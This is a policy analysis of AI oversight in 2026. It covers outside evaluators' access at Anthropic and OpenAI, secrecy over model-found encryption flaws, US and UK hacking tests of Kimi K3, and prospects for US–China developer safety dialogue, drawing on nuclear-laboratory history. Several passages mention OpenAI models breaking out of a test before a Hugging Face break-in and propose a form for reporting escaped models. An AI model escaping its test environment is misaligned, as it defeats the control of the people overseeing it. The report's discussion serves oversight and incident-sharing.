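Outside evaluators gained a lot of access in the autumn of 2026. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions.

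On 15 October Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement, which gives METR staff access similar to that of employees. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms vary a good deal.

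| Evaluator | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
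| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

All three evaluators can tell the public when redactions affect their conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

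METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The report states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

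A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't check either judgment, but they know that an informed outsider partly disagrees with the company. In May, METR also found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

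Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks a trusted evaluator's verdict is not enough, because the science of these risks is too young. Financial auditors have settled methods, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop one. Anthropic replies, in effect, that publishing everything would help criminals and competitors. That is surely true of some of the evidence but harder to believe of most of what METR found informative, though outsiders cannot tell.

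At OpenAI, the dispute is over how much access outside evaluators get. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In early December Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

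The evidence so far doesn't suggest that state control caused these restrictions. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the redactions, and it had promised in September's White House accord to work with outside evaluators. OpenAI presented its programme as a way of meeting the same promise. But the accord doesn't fully explain OpenAI's commitment, since Altman made his pledge more than two weeks before the signing, after the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed people in the industry.

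Officials could help by ordering every large developer to disclose the same facts, because no company would then give away more than its rivals. They could also reduce disclosure, since a government that wants to stay ahead of China has much the same reason as Anthropic to hide how fast the company's research is going. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support and fund evaluators. Public money would make evaluators depend less on the companies but more on officials.

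### What nobody outside can check about the encryption flaws

The code-breaking discoveries of 2026 are the clearest case of developers withholding research in consultation with their government. The companies have kept their methods secret and have not named any affected algorithm.

Official notices didn't clear up the confusion. On 2 December, three federal bodies including the National Security Agency said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, in a separate statement, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), from a little-known outlet called The Rupture Brief, reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Bitcoin uses a kind of mathematics called elliptic curves to prove who authorised a payment,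 and its owners still don't know whether the flaws affect it.

The companies themselves made the best argument for openness when they wrote in their joint statement that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Outsiders can't repeat an attempt without reading how it was done. But publishing the method now could expose messages and payments before anyone has replaced the weak systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will probably take longer.

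Security researchers normally publish once the danger has passed, and whether the companies do the same will be a useful test. If the companies still kept the methods secret years after most systems had moved, protecting users would no longer explain the secrecy.

### How two governments tested a Chinese model

Foreign governments can test Chinese models without much help from the developer. On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the US Commerce Department's testing center (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of the model's hacking abilities (CAISI, 2026).

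One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The other is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 17 | 28.5 |
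| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 did better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model at hacking and reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. However, the simulated network had no defenders. The testers had also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary users of those models would have got less help.

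UK AISI, the British institute, tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as open models, which makes them better examples of what downloadable weights make possible than Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 assessment came out before the weights were available, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline of 27 July, and the testers said the model's hosting setup had limited them to a selection of tests. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 as an open model once it could download the weights, which Moonshot later released.

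If Beijing stopped such releases, foreigners could still test Chinese models online, as they did with Kimi K3. But the developer could block the testers, monitor their questions or change the model between tests. Researchers could no longer study the model's internal workings, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or repeat someone else's test on exactly the same model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has said that reproducing a test may require the weights.

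Without new weights to download, outsiders would also lose a way to check what rival governments say about the models. American officials have an interest in reporting that Chinese models are behind or dangerous, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can test those claims. The one benefit would be that criminals couldn't download new models with weak safeguards either.

### What Chinese developers publish about safety

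Chinese developers publish a lot about how they build their models but much less about the models' risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, surveyed the leading developers in 2025 and found that only a small minority had published safety test results with their models. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed voluntary commitments on safety testing and transparency.

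The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave DeepSeek and Z.ai a D and Alibaba a D-minus in its winter 2025 safety index. But Meta and xAI also got Ds, and no company scored above a C-plus, so nationality explains only part of the difference. Both surveys are also old for this industry, and practice may have changed during 2026.

Outsiders can still get some safety information. DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included safety tests that were missing from the original January version, partly because the journal's reviewers had asked for more. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns in its release notes for Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as hacking and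 help with biological weapons, so state support can add to public knowledge.

State control has so far added little to what outsiders can learn about the models. Chinese developers send the results of their compulsory chatbot assessments to the regulator but don't have to publish them, and many of the tests concern political content rather than the dangers that foreign evaluators look for. Foreigners can instead download the models and test them themselves, which they can't do with the best American models. If Beijing restricted open releases without requiring developers to publish more, foreigners would have neither the reports nor the weights.

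## Can AI developers in rival countries still talk to each other about safety?

Engineers can study a foreign rival's models through published reports and downloadable weights, but they need lab-to-lab dialogue to ask the people who built them why a safeguard failed. Lab-to-lab dialogue means direct technical exchange between research organisations in different countries. No standing channel of this kind is publicly known between an American and a Chinese frontier developer. Existing contacts run through academics, intermediaries and governments.

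| Contact | Latest known step | Developers' own staff |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Meeting in Shanghai, July 2025 | Few, since most participants are academics |
| Concordia AI, a Beijing safety group | Visit to OpenAI, October 2026 | American staff only |
| Singapore Consensus on research priorities | Second edition, July 2026 | American staff attended the 2025 meeting |
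| Seoul commitments | Signed from May 2024 | Companies in both countries made the same promises separately |
| US–China government dialogue | Summit in Shenzhen, November 2026 | None named in public accounts |

### Scientists and go-betweens

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. Participants include Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The latest meeting listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. These scientists can agree on what would be dangerous, but they can't make commitments on behalf of companies.

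Developers' staff have joined other unofficial talks, mostly from Western companies. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had sent people to two meetings in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The leading Chinese AI companies did not take part.

In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI briefed OpenAI's technical staff in San Francisco on Chinese safety research, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), which relies on a Politico report. Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that Concordia hosted. The American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States agreed to do the same. Concordia can describe Chinese developers' views on this, but it doesn't train frontier models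 and can't make commitments for the developers that do.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a shared list of research problems, including how to assess the risk of losing control of a system. WIRED reported that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta attended the meeting behind the 2025 edition. The Chinese participants WIRED mentioned came from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

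The Seoul commitments are the closest American and Chinese developers have come to a shared policy. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would identify severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep those risks below limits they had set. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only one from mainland China, though MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. The US government blacklisted Zhipu eight months after it signed.

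*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, where parties pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, where they work on it together. By that definition the Seoul commitments are coordination. American developers have something closer to collaboration among themselves. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with no Chinese members at the time, announced an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models.

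### Talks between the governments

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Trump administration and the Chinese government agreed to new safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

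On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents. The talks left out chip controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Six days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that both sides had agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

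Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

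The public accounts don't list any developer's engineers among the participants. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that they also don't explain who will staff the incident channel or what happens after an alert. If a Chinese model escaped from a test, the warning might have to pass from its developer to a ministry in Beijing, then to Washington, and only then to the American engineers who could use it. A misunderstanding or a political objection could delay it at any of those steps.

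Some American developers want governments to set up this kind of system. On 23 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

### What the law forbids and what only deters

Beijing can stop a researcher from meeting Americans abroad by refusing permission to travel, but that refusal doesn't forbid a video call with them or a meeting in Shanghai. Having to ask permission also deters people, because a researcher may not want officials to wonder why he is so interested in meeting OpenAI.

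Export rules forbid some conversations, because an American engineer needs a licence to tell a Chinese colleague about controlled, unpublished technology. Plenty of safety research falls outside the controls. But after the June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos, a careful company can't be sure what the Commerce Department will control next, and Beijing's October proposal creates similar doubts for Chinese developers. Both sides therefore have reason to discuss only work they have already published, where a private conversation adds least.

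Americans may talk to a company on the Entity List, Washington's trade blacklist, as long as they pass on no controlled technology. Many organisations stay further away than the law requires. In May 2019, after Washington listed Huawei, the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. American companies were also unsure what they could say in technical standards bodies that included Huawei, so in 2020 the department let them share certain technology there without a licence. In 2022 it extended this exemption to other listed organisations. Washington could write a similar exemption for AI safety work with Z.ai.

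Competition law in both countries restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A pact between OpenAI and DeepSeek to delay their next models could break those laws even if both companies had good motives, and swapping prices or release dates would be risky too. Exchanging reports of hazards is much safer. In 2014 the American competition authorities said properly designed sharing of cyberattack information was unlikely to cause a problem. So competition law may forbid the mutual slowdown that American researchers asked Concordia about, at least without government backing, but it may only make lawyers cautious about most other safety talks.

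**Accusations of copying.** A developer may lawfully meet a company that it accuses of copying its models, and may choose which trade secrets to reveal. But Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of sending millions of improper requests to Claude. If a Moonshot engineer asked how Anthropic detects misuse, he might want to protect his own model or to avoid detection next time. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes such accusations as part of the background to the government talks as well.

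**Fear of seeming disloyal** works only by deterring people, and it is the hardest barrier to measure because there is no record of meetings that nobody dared to propose. Two Republican lawmakers have reportedly opened an investigation into American companies that merely use Chinese models. In China, some researchers have handed their passports to their employers. The former American officials quoted by Chow defend safety talks partly because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument could give Chinese security officials good reason to keep their country's engineers at home.

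### What can rivals safely share?

Even if there were no legal obstacles, a developer might refuse to share safety research because it could make a rival's models better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer, is a well-known example of such research. It made models less likely to produce harmful answers and much more useful to customers.

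Bucknall and colleagues suggest checking any proposed exchange for four dangers. The exchange could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal other sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. They apply these checks to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used for training | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself |
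| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country shapes the standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A joint computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build something harmful |
| Evaluation | Measuring a model's hacking ability | Testers reveal how to get more out of a model |

They judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluation. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can be limited to confirming a specific claim, as under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner might hide a flaw in a jointly built verification tool so that it could cheat later, but the developers could publish the code and pay outsiders to look for such flaws.

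The risk varies a good deal within each area. Measuring how often a model produces false or biased answers reveals little of military value, while measuring its hacking ability may reveal a lot. Helping a rival on purpose also sometimes makes sense. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent nuclear weapons from being detonated without authorisation, because an accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too.

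These are expert judgements, and nobody has measured how much any of these exchanges would help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues don't compare the benefits of the four areas either, so the safest topics may not be the most useful. Some of the paper's authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and presumably favour cooperation. But Bucknall and colleagues do explain why a government could reasonably allow one conversation about safety and forbid another.

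### An incident form and a hacking test

Suppose OpenAI and DeepSeek agreed on a one-page form for reporting a model that breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's models did before the Hugging Face break-in. The form would record when the model got out, what kind of system it reached, whether anyone had stopped it, and whether other developers should look for the same weakness. It would leave out the model's weights, training methods and the details of any unfixed software flaw.

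DeepSeek couldn't use such a report to build a better model. It would learn that OpenAI's models were capable of the break-in, but OpenAI disclosed that publicly anyway. The form contains no prices or release dates that could raise competition-law concerns, and probably no controlled technology. A dishonest company could still raise a false alarm or stay silent about a real escape, so the reports would be more useful if the two sides could verify them. Even without verification, a truthful report could prevent the same accident at the other company.

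A joint test of hacking ability is much riskier. In the simulated network attack that American and British testers used in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not get nearly as far as the best American models. If OpenAI and Moonshot ran that test together, the testers would have to draw out a model's best performance to find out how much harm it could do. As a simple example of how much this can matter, Bucknall and colleagues note that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and that some developers later built the instruction into their products.

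If OpenAI's engineers explained their methods for getting the best performance from a model, Moonshot could apply them to Kimi K3 and might close part of the gap. The test would also give Moonshot a score it could try to improve, whatever its intentions. Joint testing might require access to each other's models and test systems, which a hostile partner could copy or tamper with. The Americans would probably also need an export licence first.

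The two companies could instead each test their own models and tell the other only whether the models had exceeded an agreed danger level. That would reveal far less, but each would have to take the other's word for the result. The idea therefore depends heavily on verification, and verification methods are still immature.

### How American and Russian weapons scientists got permission

Scientists at American and Soviet weapons laboratories worked under much tighter state control than any AI developer does today. They still built one of the most successful exchanges between rivals, which began with verification. In 1988 they worked at each other's nuclear test sites to compare ways of measuring the size of an explosion, according to an interview published by Los Alamos National Laboratory. The results allowed the two countries to ratify a treaty in 1990 that limited tests to 150 kilotons.

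Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, wanted to go further. Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate*, a review of the book he edited about the exchange, describes his struggle to get permission to talk to his Soviet counterparts. He persuaded the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, in early December 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992, after both governments approved, the directors of Russia's two weapons design laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and the American directors then visited the formerly secret cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk (Stanford FSI's *Nuclear cooperation essential*).

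The scientists started with unclassified physics. Lindemuth argues that this work helped lead to cooperation on more sensitive matters, above all controlling nuclear material. From 1994, the laboratories helped Russian institutes guard and count their plutonium and enriched uranium, which were kept in poorly protected buildings and could have been stolen.

Hecker (2023) wrote in *Epilogue* that, more than 20 years after the Soviet collapse, Russia had lost very little nuclear material and nobody had stolen or sold a weapon. He was describing his own life's work, and the Russian authorities had their own strong reasons to protect the stockpile, so we can't tell how much the laboratories contributed. But they probably did the technical part, since few other people knew how to handle the material and what a thief would look for.

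The conditions were unusually favourable, though. Russia's laboratories were desperate for money. Vladimir Nechai, one of the Russian directors who visited America in 1992, killed himself in 1996 when he could no longer pay his staff. The Russian and American laboratories also weren't competing for customers. Chinese AI developers, by contrast, are growing, compete with American companies all over the world, and want chips that the American government won't let them buy.

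### How the Chinese exchange collapsed

After their success with Russia, American weapons laboratories tried the same approach with China. In the mid-1990s, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began an exchange with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed how to guard nuclear material and how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and in July 1998 they held a demonstration in Beijing of a system for protecting and counting nuclear material.

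The exchange ended within a year. A US House committee led by Christopher Cox spent the second half of 1998 investigating Chinese acquisition of American technology. In a report declassified in May 1999, it accused China of stealing secret information about American warheads. In March 1999 Los Alamos had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling defence information. The judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

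The most famous theft the committee alleged, of information about the W88 warhead, would have happened before the exchange began. There was little reason to blame the exchange, but it ended anyway. Congress restricted foreign visits to the laboratories, and few American scientists would have wanted to request another trip to China. Another problem was that NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May, and Beijing broke off its arms-control talks with Washington.

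This case resembles AI more closely than the Russian one does. The US government saw China as a rising rival, and suspicion of theft ended even talks about keeping plutonium safe. In 2004 the two countries resumed cooperation on nuclear security, but now through the US Energy Department and the China Atomic Energy Authority. The laboratories could not have restarted it by themselves.

### Permission closes some doors and opens others

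State control can prevent an exchange, but it can also make one more valuable. Hecker needed government permission to lawfully discuss much with the Russians, but once he had it, he and his colleagues could enter secret cities and help protect the Russian state's plutonium, which no group of private citizens could have done. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, can invite Concordia to their office, but nobody at the meeting can promise that either country will slow its AI development.

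A government can also remove legal obstacles by approving a researcher's trip, licensing the technology he wants to discuss or exempting a blacklisted company. It can order or approve a joint delay that competing companies couldn't safely agree to on their own. An engineer who attends with official approval has less reason to fear seeming disloyal. If Washington and Beijing listed the topics and the engineers they would allow, DeepSeek and OpenAI could probably talk more freely about incidents than they can now.

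So far the governments have done more to tighten control than to grant that kind of permission. They held their September 2026 dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Bessent put his proposal for incident warnings to a vice-premier. That gives the talks political weight, but trade negotiators can't explain why a safeguard failed. Developers' engineers attending a later round would be the clearest sign that the talks were starting to make up for the private conversations that travel and export rules discourage.

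Official talks have drawbacks even when the right people attend. Engineers may be less frank about their companies' mistakes in front of officials, particularly foreign ones. A government can also suspend the talks over an unrelated dispute, as China did with nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Unofficial meetings can be harder to stop. IDAIS met in Shanghai in July 2025, three months after the United States and China had raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%.

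The American and Russian laboratories still needed their governments' permission to work together, even after some of their scientists had known each other for more than twenty years. In late 2014, after the West had imposed sanctions over Crimea, Moscow told Washington that it would stop most of the joint work on securing nuclear material in Russia.
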